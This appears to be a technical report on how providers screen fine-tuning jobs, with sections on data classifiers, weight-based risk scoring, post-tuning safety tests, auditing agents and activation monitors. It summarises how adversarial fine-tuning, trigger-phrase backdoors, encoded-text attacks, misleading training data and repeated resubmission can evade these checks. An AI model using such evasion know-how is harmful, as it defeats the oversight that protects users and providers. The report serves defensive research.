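In a blog post about refusals and content filters on deployed models, AWS concedes that these safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate business need. Its examples of legitimate users are police analysts reviewing threats, health workers processing notes from crisis interventions, and platforms moderating users' reports. A data classifier has the same difficulty because it processes the text of an upload without any information about the customer's purpose.

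Ayala (2025) describes such a case in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*. Ayala's organisation was building a classifier, and its job on Microsoft's service failed because the check counted 70 violent examples in the validation file, which customers use to measure progress during training. Ayala wrote that the organisation couldn't just delete those examples because the classifier needed them. The organisation already had approval to change the content filters on its deployed models, but the data check still applied.

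Much of this burden is still hypothetical for biology and security firms, because none of Microsoft's four categories covers dangerous biology or hacking. A provider that had used unlearning to remove such knowledge from its model might well want to add categories for it. The screen could then reject a security firm's file for explaining how a piece of malware works, or a virology lab's file for describing how a virus infects cells. The provider would be selling these customers a model with less knowledge of their fields while rejecting the data that could restore it.

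### Data with nothing to flag

New topic categories could catch hazardous text that a customer uploads to teach the model directly. They could also catch general biology papers like the ten that restored most of the WMDP biology score in Łucki and colleagues' experiment, but a filter strict enough to reject those papers would also reject nearly every file from a biology firm.

Filtering by topic would do much less against benign relearning from general data. Jin and colleagues had already removed the life-science subsets from the instructions that restored biology knowledge in the October 2026 experiments, so even a perfect topic filter would have let those instructions through.

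If the ten harmful jobs in the base-rate example were all of this kind, the check would catch none of them and still produce its 100 false alarms. A lower threshold would flag more honest customers and would catch any of the ten only by luck. "Harmful" would be an odd word for these jobs, since the customers might not know that their data restore anything.

Screening can also miss data that weakens a model's refusals. A classifier that looks for violence or hatred would find little to flag in Alpaca, Dolly or Qi and colleagues' ten examples of obedience, yet training on each of the three weakened refusals. To catch such files, a provider has to consider how training on an example would change the model, as well as the example's content.

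### Scoring an example by its effect

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to screen training data for examples that could make a model stop refusing harmful requests. The method, SQSD (Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation), estimates how far each example would push the model's weights towards those of a version trained to be harmful.

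The researchers made two altered copies of the original model. They trained one on 3,000 harmful examples and used preference tuning to push the other towards safer answers. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights gives a danger direction and a safety direction. To check the danger direction, they moved three models' weights along it without further training, and all three became less safe. Moving along the safety direction made two of them safer. The third, Llama-2-7B-Chat, was already so cautious that it did not improve consistently.

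To score an example z, the method computes the weight change that a single training step on it would cause. It then compares that change with the two directions in every weight matrix that LoRA adjusts:

$$\text{SQSD}(z) = \sum_{m} \Big[\cos\big(\Delta W_m(z),\, V_{\text{danger},m}\big) - \cos\big(\Delta W_m(z),\, V_{\text{safety},m}\big)\Big]$$

ΔW_m(z) is the change to matrix m, and V_danger,m and V_safety,m are the parts of the two directions that belong to that matrix. A cosine of 1 means two changes point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. If an example's update to a matrix has a cosine of 0.03 with the danger direction and −0.01 with the safety direction, that matrix adds 0.04 to the example's score.

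As a rough rule, for small steps, an update points towards the harmful copy if that copy gives the example's answer a higher probability than the starting model does. A harmless answer therefore tends to score high if it resembles what the harmful copy would say.

Using cosines removes the effect of the update's size, which would otherwise distort the ranking. Very short answers produce large updates, partly because the model assigns a low probability to an answer ending after a few words. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues skipped this correction, the 1,000 highest-scoring Dolly examples had answers averaging 12 tokens. But short answers are not especially dangerous, since training on the shortest, which averaged three tokens, gave a harmful-answer rate of only 1.8%.

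To test the scores, the researchers ranked all the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by score and took five groups of 1,000, spaced evenly from highest to lowest. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each group. The table gives the resulting harmful-answer rates for one of their two danger directions.

| Model and data | Highest scores | Second group | Middle group | Fourth group | Lowest scores |
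| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 30.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

These differences are large, given that each group came from a public dataset of ordinary instructions. Across both danger directions, the rate fell steadily from group to group in 10 of 12 comparisons. A provider could use such scores to drop the riskiest examples before training, but it might have to drop many. Llama-3.1-8B still answered 57.3% of harmful requests after training on the second Dolly group.

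The researchers also ranked the examples with a reward model, an ordinary classifier that reads the text and scores how safe it is. It was much worse than SQSD at ordering the middle groups, but it found the most dangerous examples nearly as well. On average, the harmful-answer rates after training on the highest and lowest groups differed by 49.9 percentage points with SQSD and by 43.8 with the reward model. This suggests that the text of these examples does contain some signs of risk. A provider's data classifier might still accept them, because the least safe example in a harmless collection can fall far below any reasonable threshold for rejection.

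The results also depend on which harmful requests the researchers used. The table uses a collection called CategoricalHarmfulQA. On another collection, AdvBench, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers 76.0% of the time after training on the middle Alpaca group, compared with 70.0% after training on the highest-scoring group. A provider that trusted the ranking would have treated the middle group as fairly safe.

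The scores work best when the method computes updates from a partly tuned model whose safety is already sensitive to small changes. With a less sensitive starting point, the rate for the highest-scoring Dolly group on Qwen3-8B fell from 71.3% to 38.4%, and the groups no longer came out in order. In 3 of the 12 comparisons, the researchers passed over the most sensitive starting point because its scores did not predict the damage consistently. They could do this because they had already measured the damage, but a provider screening a new file has no such measurements and should probably expect somewhat worse results.

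### What effect scoring costs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't report running time or dollar cost, but their settings allow a rough estimate of the training required. Building a danger direction takes 3,750 training updates, from 3,000 examples in batches of eight over ten epochs. The safety direction takes another 7,000 to 9,000 updates. The starting point comes from a trial run on 5,000 ordinary examples, which takes 6,250 more. The researchers also test the model's safety every 150 updates. A provider would do all this once for each original model.

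For every job, the method must compute a gradient for each example in the customer's file, which takes as much computation as one epoch of training. It appears to need two gradients per example, because it uses different starting points for the two directions. If the phone company trains for three epochs, scoring its file would increase the job's computation by between one-third and two-thirds. An ordinary data classifier reads each example only once and can be a much smaller model.

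A provider could save money by computing the scores on a small model and using them for a larger one, since an 8-billion-parameter scorer would need roughly a quarter of the computing of one with 32 billion. Scores from Qwen3-8B put the groups in the right order for Qwen3-32B, whose harmful-answer rate was 28.9% after training on the highest-scoring Dolly group and 2.0% after the lowest. Scores also transferred between Qwen and Llama models, though less well. With groups based on Qwen3-8B's scores, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful-answer rate of 28.0% even after training on the lowest-scoring group. Nobody has shown that the scores transfer to models as large as those leading providers sell.

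SQSD measures the risk of lost refusals but does not protect against the return of removed knowledge, because both of its directions come from training on safe and unsafe answers. A provider could in principle use the weight change from its own unlearning to compute another direction, then look for examples that would reverse that change, as later training did in Kodama and colleagues' small networks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not test such a score, and it might flag a large share of ordinary files because many kinds of harmless data bring knowledge back.

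### Judging examples one at a time

Data classifiers and SQSD both score each example without regard to the rest of the file. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found that judging each example alone is limited in principle in how well it can prevent misuse.

A simpler problem with files submitted in good faith is that the damage depends on the whole job. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B while it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. Early in training, the weights moved quickly in the danger direction, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the weights moved more slowly, yet the score fell from 4 to below 1. Examples that would have done little harm at the start could therefore do much more after earlier ones had moved the weights. Larger datasets also did more damage. The same model's safety score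 was 3.8 after training on 3,000 Alpaca examples and −0.3 after 50,000.

The learning rate can matter as much as the examples. For models trained on the highest-scoring Dolly group, cutting the learning rate to a fifth of its usual value lowered the harmful-answer rate from 71.3% to 13.9%. A provider can therefore use SQSD to find the riskiest examples in the phone company's file, but not to predict how many harmful requests the tuned model will answer.

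## Testing the model before and after tuning

The most reliable way to learn how many harmful requests a tuned model will answer is to send it some after training. OpenAI and Microsoft both do this at the end of a fine-tuning job, before the customer can use the model. A post-tuning evaluation can catch damage from a training file that looked harmless, because it measures the result of training instead of predicting it from the data. But it can find only the failures that its questions cover, and the two published tests check for harmful answers, not for the return of removed knowledge.

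### OpenAI's and Microsoft's tests

OpenAI checks each tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, propaganda, sensitive data, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts such as shoplifting. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many of the model's answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category was responsible. It doesn't publish the thresholds or the number of test requests.

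*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes a job log in which training took 42 minutes and the safety test another 13. In a log from *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the test's internal name is refusals_v3. The test can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Customers in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* describe jobs that stopped because of faults in the testing service. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer repeated a job that had passed, using the same data, seed and settings, and the model failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this, so the test may have changed while the model stayed much the same.

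Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and checks the replies for the same four categories of harm that it looks for in the training data. If harmful replies exceed "an acceptable rate", which Microsoft doesn't specify, the customer can't deploy the model and doesn't pay for the training.

Microsoft's test of tuned models draws on the same built-in metrics as its service for testing finished applications. In that service, one GPT-4o model generates hostile prompts and another labels the replies. The evaluators that Microsoft offers customers score each reply from 0 to 7 for severity, and by default a reply fails if it scores 4 or more. The defect rate is the share of replies that fail. The test of tuned models may use different cut-offs.

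### No published test for returned knowledge

A model that has regained knowledge of dangerous biology could pass both tests. OpenAI's category for illicit acts might include requests about weapons, but a model that refuses them passes even if it could answer them accurately. Microsoft's scale measures how threatening, graphic or hateful a reply is, so a textbook-style answer about a dangerous virus would probably score near zero. Microsoft also offers evaluators for copyrighted text, insecure code and several other risks, but none for hazardous knowledge.

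No provider appears to publish a test for whether fine-tuning has restored removed knowledge, though some may run one privately. The closest check OpenAI describes came with GPT-5. The company classifies customers' requests by risk, warns organisations that repeatedly seek hazardous information, and cuts off those that continue, usually after seven days. This check examines requests to a model already in use, so it can't show before release whether a customer's fine-tuning job restored removed knowledge.

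The gap matters only if a provider offers an unlearned model for tuning. Such a provider would need a second test.

### The same questions for both models

A provider would learn more by testing the original and tuned models on the same harmful requests and WMDP questions, and judging the change in each score. Microsoft already lets customers compare the two models with its safety evaluators, and the auditing agent in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) also has access to both.

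The change in a model's harmful-answer rate matters because original models differ so much. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, their rates ranged from 0.7% to 24.3%. Under a fixed limit of 20%, Ministral-8B would fail after a tuning job that lowered its rate from 24.3% to 21.9%, while Qwen3-14B would pass after one that raised its rate from 1.4% to 13.2%. A fixed limit is still useful as a second check, since a model that was unsafe to begin with shouldn't pass just because tuning made it no worse.

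Using the same requests for both models also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 300 harmful requests, the original model answers 6 and the tuned model answers 18. Between the two tests, 13 requests changed from refused to answered and 1 changed the other way. If tuning had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the probability that at least 13 of the 14 went towards answering would be

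$$\frac{\binom{14}{13}+\binom{14}{14}}{2^{14}} = \frac{15}{16{,}384} \approx 0.0009$$

or about one in 1,100.

A return of knowledge can be much easier to detect. In the October 2026 experiments, ordinary training raised the WMDP biology score of an unlearned Qwen3.5 from 44.1% to 78.3%. A sample of 100 questions would be enough to detect a gain of that size, because the standard error of the difference would be about 6.5 points. A provider would need to run all the biology questions only to detect a small gain.

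A higher score is harder to interpret. The removed knowledge may have returned, but the customer's file may instead have taught the model biology openly, or training on questions and answers may have made it better at taking tests. Four-choice questions on unrelated subjects would help test for better test-taking, which should raise those scores too. Someone would have to look at the file to rule out that it taught biology. The provider should also keep the model's score from before unlearning, 83.2% in this case, because it shows how much knowledge there was to regain.

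### Models tuned from tuned models

Customers can train a model in stages, so a before-and-after comparison needs a fixed starting point. OpenAI lets customers start a new fine-tuning job from a previously tuned model. Microsoft calls this continuous fine-tuning and also lets customers start from a saved checkpoint.

Suppose a provider lets each job raise the harmful-answer rate by up to five percentage points over the model it started from. A customer could begin at 2% and pass four times in a row, at 7%, 12%, 17% and 22%. If the provider compared every result with the original model, the second job would fail. Removed knowledge could return in the same gradual way, if each job restored a few points of a WMDP score. This could happen without the customer intending it, for example if the phone company retrained its assistant every few months as its tariffs changed.

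OpenAI's and Microsoft's fixed thresholds have the advantage of not changing with the starting model. But Microsoft keeps only the pass or fail result, so its records wouldn't show that a customer's models were getting steadily worse while still passing. To detect this, Microsoft would have to store the scores or test the models again. It should be easy to identify the original model for comparison, since Microsoft includes its name in the tuned model's name.

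### What 100 test requests can miss

A model that answers 2% of harmful requests has a 13% chance of getting through 100 test requests without answering any:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a provider needs to test roughly 3/p requests, where p is the model's true rate of harmful answers. That is about 150 requests for a rate of 2% and almost 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of those the model will face, which they rarely are.

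Dividing the requests among categories makes each category's result less certain. If a provider spread 100 requests evenly over 13 categories, each would get about eight. A model that answered one in ten of the harmful requests in some category would then have a 43% chance of answering none of those eight.

A test that tolerates some harmful answers can block a model whose true rate is within the limit and pass one whose true rate exceeds it. Suppose a provider blocks any model that answers more than 5 of 100 harmful requests. A model with a true rate of 4% would fail 21% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% would pass 18% of the time. If the customer could retrain and resubmit the 8% model twice, with a fresh set of requests each time, its chance of passing at least once would rise to about 45%. With 1,000 requests and a limit of 50, the 4% model would fail about 5% of the time, and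 the 8% model would almost never pass.

### Seeds, epochs and temperature

Safety scores also depend on seemingly unimportant details of training and testing. Fraser and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, measured the effects of several such details on 150 tuned checkpoints. They trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and Dolly, using five random seeds per job and saving a checkpoint after each of five epochs. The remaining checkpoints came from an experiment with rewritten answers. They tested the checkpoints on 440 harmful requests.

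Tuning on Alpaca or Dolly always raised the harmful-answer rate, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama answered 73% of the requests after four epochs on Dolly with one seed and 82% with another. More epochs either raised the rate further or left it at its new level. Raising the temperature (the randomness in choosing each token) from 0 to 0.7 increased the average rate for Llama but made no clear difference for Mistral.

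At a temperature of 0.7, the same model could give different results each time, and tuned models generally varied more than the originals. When one tuned Llama model was given the same request for abusive text about Asian students more than once, it scolded the user in one reply and wrote the abuse in another.

This last kind of variation is measurement error, which a provider can reduce by sending each request several times. Differences between seeds, however, are real differences between models. A provider that tests the exact model it is about to release doesn't need to average over seeds, but it can't assume that a file that passed once will pass again. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the rates for three seeds of the same job typically differed by 5 points. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds crossed the researchers' ten-point threshold for weakened refusals but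 others did not.

In the experiment with rewritten answers, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but had Llama write the answers. Training Llama on its own answers did much less damage, so new content in the data seems to matter more than training itself.

They also tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which gives a rare outside view of models that have passed OpenAI's test. On average, the tuned models answered fewer harmful requests than the original did. The researchers credit OpenAI's safeguards, though they could not see what these were. Despite the lower average, some of the harmful replies were more toxic than anything the original wrote, including a threat to kill someone for voting. Independent testing also has risks. Partway through, OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten questions in the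 test.

### Disagreements between tests and judges

A tuned model can look safer or more dangerous than the original depending on which requests are used to test it. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests from four sets. After training on school maths, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than before on one set and more on another.

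The software that grades the answers can also be wrong. Some models trained on multiple-choice science questions learned to reply to almost everything with a single letter. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful text, labelled many of these replies unsafe. Qwen3-4B's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after this training, at least partly because of these mislabelled replies. The phone company could have the same problem if it trained a model to sort customers' messages with one-word labels. A provider that relied on Llama Guard might block the model, even though a one-word reply to a request for malware is useless to an attacker.

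Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend measuring perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to another language model. High perplexity can be a sign that a reply makes no sense. The results might also be more meaningful if the test requests use the same format as the customer's task.

In their experiments, harmful answers generally increased during the first two epochs and then declined. Fraser and colleagues saw no such decline, so the pattern may depend on the data or the training settings. Where it occurs, an early checkpoint could be more dangerous than the final model. OpenAI lets customers use the last three checkpoints, but its guide doesn't say whether the company tests each one separately.

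Counting refusals and counting harmful answers can also lead to different conclusions. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied both measures to 91,090 answers to harmful requests, and they gave different results for 9,653, or about 11%. In 92% of these cases, the answer contained no recognised refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. A provider that counted only refusals would treat these answers as failures, while one that counted only harmful answers would not notice that the model had stopped refusing.

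### Trial tunings before launch

Post-tuning evaluations examine one customer's model at a time. A provider can also test a model before offering it to anyone. It tunes copies of the model on ordinary data, such as instructions, customer-service conversations and general web text, then measures how often each copy refuses requests and how much of the removed knowledge has returned. If much of it has, the provider can withhold the model or change how it removes the knowledge.

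The trials should cover the range of settings customers can choose, including the highest learning rate and the most epochs, with several seeds for each. They are expensive, but the provider has to run them only for each original model, not for every job. The October 2026 experiments were in effect such trials, and their results would have given a provider that planned to rely on RMU reason to reconsider.

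Short trials can reveal a problem but may understate it. In Cao and colleagues' runs that ended with weakened refusals, the typical rise in the harmful-answer rate was 9 points after 25 of the 200 training steps and 22 points at the end. For removed knowledge, a single measurement at the end could also understate recovery, which sometimes rises and then falls as training continues. A provider should therefore test several checkpoints from each run.

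Even if none of 20 trial datasets restores any removed knowledge, the share of customers' files that would do so could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the 20 datasets are a random sample of what customers upload. A provider also can't safely reuse the results for a different model, as OLMo-2-13B's unusual reaction to maths problems showed.

OpenAI has published a precedent, though it concerned releasing a model's weights rather than offering a fine-tuning API. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI was about to release. Developers of other open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of what an attacker could turn it into. The researchers therefore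 tuned their own copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

The tuned copies scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, and o3 was below the level OpenAI classifies as high risk. In biology, the tuned copies were at most slightly better than other open models of the time, and in cybersecurity the extra training changed little. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. A provider repeating the exercise now would have to compare its model with much stronger ones.

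Trials need to separate refusals from knowledge, because testing only the released model can show that it refuses without showing how much it knows. On one test of written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused the questions. After tuning, it scored above the baseline for human experts.

Wallace and colleagues studied an attacker with far more freedom than a fine-tuning API allows, so their results suggest an upper limit on what a customer could do. The results don't show what effect fine-tuning on harmless files would have, so a provider would also need trials on ordinary data.

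### Comparing internal features

A set of test questions covers only the changes that someone thought to look for. *Reviving Your MNEME*, by Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), presents a method of looking for unexpected changes by comparing the model's activations before and after tuning. The method does not need the customer's training data.

The researchers run about 200 million tokens of general text through both models and record the activations at one layer. They then train a small network, called a cross-coder, to describe both sets of activations with a shared list of features. Each feature ideally stands for one recognisable subject, such as religion or statistics. In simplified form,

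$$z = \text{TopK}\big(E(a_{\text{original}},\, a_{\text{tuned}})\big), \qquad \hat a_{\text{original}} = z D_{\text{original}}, \qquad \hat a_{\text{tuned}} = z D_{\text{tuned}}$$

The a's are the two models' activations for the same text, and E combines them into a list of about 100,000 features. TopK keeps only around 100 features active at a time and sets the rest to zero. The two D's rebuild each model's activations from the same active features. Because the list is shared, the researchers can estimate how strong each feature is in each model and find those that tuning has amplified or weakened. Another language model then describes a feature based on the passages that activate it most.

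In a test on three models, MNEME predicted with 92% to 98% accuracy which academic subjects RMU unlearning had damaged. The table gives its accuracy at finding harmful changes after three kinds of fine-tuning. The naive guess is GPT-4o's judgment of what was likely to change, made without access to either model's activations.

| Training data | MNEME | Naive guess | Random guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
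| Insecure code | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Ten examples of obedience | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| Alpaca | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

MNEME was much better than the naive guess on insecure code and obedience, where the harm was less predictable. It had no advantage on ordinary instructions. Kassem and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had inferred that such training can erase safe behaviour. A provider would already know this, but it needs to find out whether a particular fine-tuning job has erased that behaviour.

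The figures in the table are also weaker evidence than they look. They appear to come from tests in which every case was a real harmful change, so a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%. They don't indicate how often MNEME would wrongly flag the phone company's model if its refusals were intact. The unlearning test involved hazardous knowledge, but it measured which subjects a model had lost. A provider could in principle compare an unlearned model with its tuned version and look for biology features that had grown stronger, but Kassem and colleagues did not try this.

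The method also takes a lot of compute. The phone company's job would train on about 1.8 million tokens, but MNEME has to run more than 100 times as many through each model before it can train the cross-coder. It may suit trial tunings or a few suspicious jobs better than routine use on every customer.

Comparing activations takes much less work with Cao and colleagues' linear probes, since a provider has to fit them only once for each original model. The tuned model doesn't have to write an answer, so there is no answer for a judge to grade wrongly. In each of the eight models, activations just before the answer separated harmful from harmless requests less after every tuning job that weakened refusals than after any job that did not.

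However, a provider could not use one cut-off for all its models. Some versions of Qwen3-32B had weakened refusals despite keeping 76% of the original separation, while one version of Gemma-3-12B kept its refusals with only 42%. Some loss is also normal, since even a probe for request length, which has nothing to do with harm, lost separation at this point in every tuned model. The provider would therefore have to set a cut-off for each original model by running trial tunings and measuring their effects on refusals.

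## Audits that combine data, model and use

An attacker may be able to get past both a data classifier, which checks only the customer's file, and a post-tuning evaluation, which tests only the tuned model, by training the model to refuse ordinary harmful requests and answer only those in a particular form. The file may contain nothing openly harmful, and the model passes a standard test because the test never uses that form. To find such a model, a provider has to look in the file for clues to the form and then try them on the model.

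### An auditor with access to the whole job

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an AI agent for this work. The agent was Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions but no special training. For each fine-tuning job, it could read training examples one at a time, get a summary of the whole file from a smaller model, and ask the original and tuned models the same question. It could also write short programs and run the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' study, as written or adapted to the form it had found in the file. After about 20 steps, it gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explained its reasons. A provider would choose a threshold and block any job that reached it.

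An audit of a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo tuned on ten examples of obedience shows why adapting the test matters. The tuned model gave harmful answers to 10% of the requests with an ordinary system prompt and to 84% with the system prompt from the training file. The original model gave none with the training file's prompt.

The researchers tested the auditor on 13 models that they had fine-tuned from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, all of which had passed the existing checks. Eight were adversarial. Two relied on a special system prompt, two on encoded text and one on a small share of bad examples in an ordinary dataset. Two had learned to write insecure code, one only after a trigger phrase. The eighth was trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model. The five benign models were trained on Alpaca, another public set of helpful answers, protein data, text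 in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

Each model went through 20 separate audits with each set of tools. That gives 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones per set, and more than 1,400 audits in total. The table shows the share of audits of adversarial models that correctly raised an alarm, at three false-alarm rates.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
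| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard refusal test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, questions and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of the file | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The main result is the 56.2% detection rate in the last row, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Combining data and model clearly helps, since the training data alone and the standard test alone each found less than a quarter of the attacks at that false-alarm rate. But with 100 benign audits, 1% is a single audit, and a stricter threshold that avoided that false alarm would have cut detection to 6.2%. Because one audit can change the result this much, the figures vary widely between rows, and the 52-point gap between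 the last two is not a reliable measure of how much the ability to write programs helps, even though that is the only difference between them. The benign audits also covered only five models, and a provider's honest customers upload far more varied data.

### What the auditor missed

With all its tools, the auditor detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It did worst on the number sequences, which contain no visible sign of harm. When it flagged them, it was often because it suspected a different kind of attack. It also had trouble with one encoding that required it to track words over long passages.

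Several of the false alarms had some basis. The auditor got the Alpaca-tuned model to list ways of destroying property, which the original model had refused to do, and the Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues count these alarms as errors because the customer in the example meant no harm, but they would be correct detections for a provider that wants to catch lost refusals whatever their cause. The alarm about the protein data was a clearer error. The auditor gave that job high risk scores because it mistook the data for false medical information, so a real biology firm might face the same suspicion.

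Repeating the audit made it more reliable. In one version, a final auditor read the conclusions of ten earlier audits and then investigated further. By examining only the training data and questioning the models, this version detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

A single audit of that kind cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average tuning job in the study cost $120. The ten-audit version would cost at least $10, and more with the full set of tools. Claude Sonnet 4 is several generations old, so a current model would probably find more. But at the published rates, a provider with ten harmful jobs in 10,000 would catch five or six of them and flag about 100 honest customers.

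An attacker who expects an audit can also write training data to mislead the auditor. The researchers tried to distract their own auditor and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Audits of the weight change

A provider can also examine the difference between the tuned and original weights, which requires neither the customer's file nor any questions to the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, first trained reference copies of a model on three kinds of data: compliance with harmful requests, refusals of them, and ordinary tasks. They averaged the weight changes in the first group to get a harmful reference, μ_H, and combined the other two groups into a harmless one, μ_N. They then approximated the weight change from an unknown job as a mixture of the two,

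$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_H\,\mu_H + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s = \frac{\gamma_H}{\gamma_H + \gamma_N}$$

where neither γ may be negative. If the best fit uses 0.3 of the harmful reference and 0.9 of the harmless one, the score s is 0.25. The score is not an estimate of the share of harmful examples in the file, but it rises with that share. Across 760 tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the two was at least 0.986 in each of four model families.

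When jobs used the same harmful requests and differed only in whether the answers complied or refused, a randomly chosen compliance job scored higher than a randomly chosen refusal job 98.8% of the time. The presence of harmful requests alone did not produce a high score.

The method has a weakness in the phone company's case because ordinary conversations, maths problems and programming tasks help define the harmless reference. A job on similar data could therefore score as harmless even if it weakened refusals. Bao and colleagues found that higher scores correlated with more harmful answers, but this doesn't show that the score would detect damage from ordinary data.

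Weight changes are harder to interpret without such references. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of the words that a weight change affected most. The language model flagged 40 of 47 fully tuned copies of a very small model with a hidden harmful behaviour, and 7 of 320 clean copies. It flagged none of 48 LoRA versions with the same behaviour, but it flagged 41 of them when it was instead given the differences between the small model's outputs before and after the weight change on six example tasks. Microsoft's service uses LoRA, so a provider like it would have learned more from those twelve short runs, six on each model, than from the summary of the weights.

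### Monitors that read activations

As the tuned model processes a customer's request, an activation monitor (a small classifier) reads the model's activations and estimates the probability that the request is harmful. The model computes these activations anyway, so the monitor adds very little computation.

Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, tested this approach on copies of Llama-3.1-70B. Some copies were trained on harmless data, including general instructions and questions about proteins. Others were trained to answer harmful requests in encoded text, which hides their meaning from ordinary filters. The monitor was a linear probe on one layer's activations at the last token of the request. The researchers fitted one probe on activations from several tuned models and tested it on others, including some that used kinds of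 encoding absent from the probe's training data.

The table shows the share of encoded harmful requests that each method caught. The ranges cover seven forms of encoding.

| Method | Worst case | Best case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0% | 0.2% |
| A separate language model, told to look for encoded text | 45.8% | 100% |
| The tuned model judging the request itself | 87.4% | 99.9% |
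| Linear probe | 96.8% | 100% |

The probe was also at least 99.6% accurate on the models with harmless training. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar encodings, but adding examples from one family of encodings improved it a lot. The tuned model judged requests fairly well, but a provider can't rely on it, because the attacker's data may have trained it to judge them wrongly.

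These results are probably better than a provider would get in practice. The harmless test material was general instructions, academic questions and protein data, which are easy to tell apart from requests for malware or weapons. A security firm's legitimate question about how an old virus works would be much harder to distinguish. Youstra and colleagues also didn't test attackers who knew about the probe, or the kind of attack Davies and colleagues describe, which hides information in harmless variations of wording.

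### Thresholds that drift

Each tuning job changes the model that the monitor reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes on two original models and applied them unchanged to later versions. Duan measured the chance that a probe scores a random positive example, such as a harmful request, above a random negative one. This chance fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after LoRA tuning, compared with 2% after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Across all the updates, it fell that much in 36% of cases for probes that detected harmful requests, and in 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that only sounded unsafe.

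The tuned models usually still contained the information, since probes refitted on them recovered most of the lost performance. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that models still represent harm after they stop refusing. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels by mapping the tuned model's activations back onto the original's, and this method worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

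Tuning can make a monitor flag many more harmless requests even when its ranking of requests stays the same. Suppose harmless requests have normally distributed scores, and the provider sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so that 1% exceed it. If tuning raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the order doesn't change, but about 15% of harmless requests now exceed the threshold.

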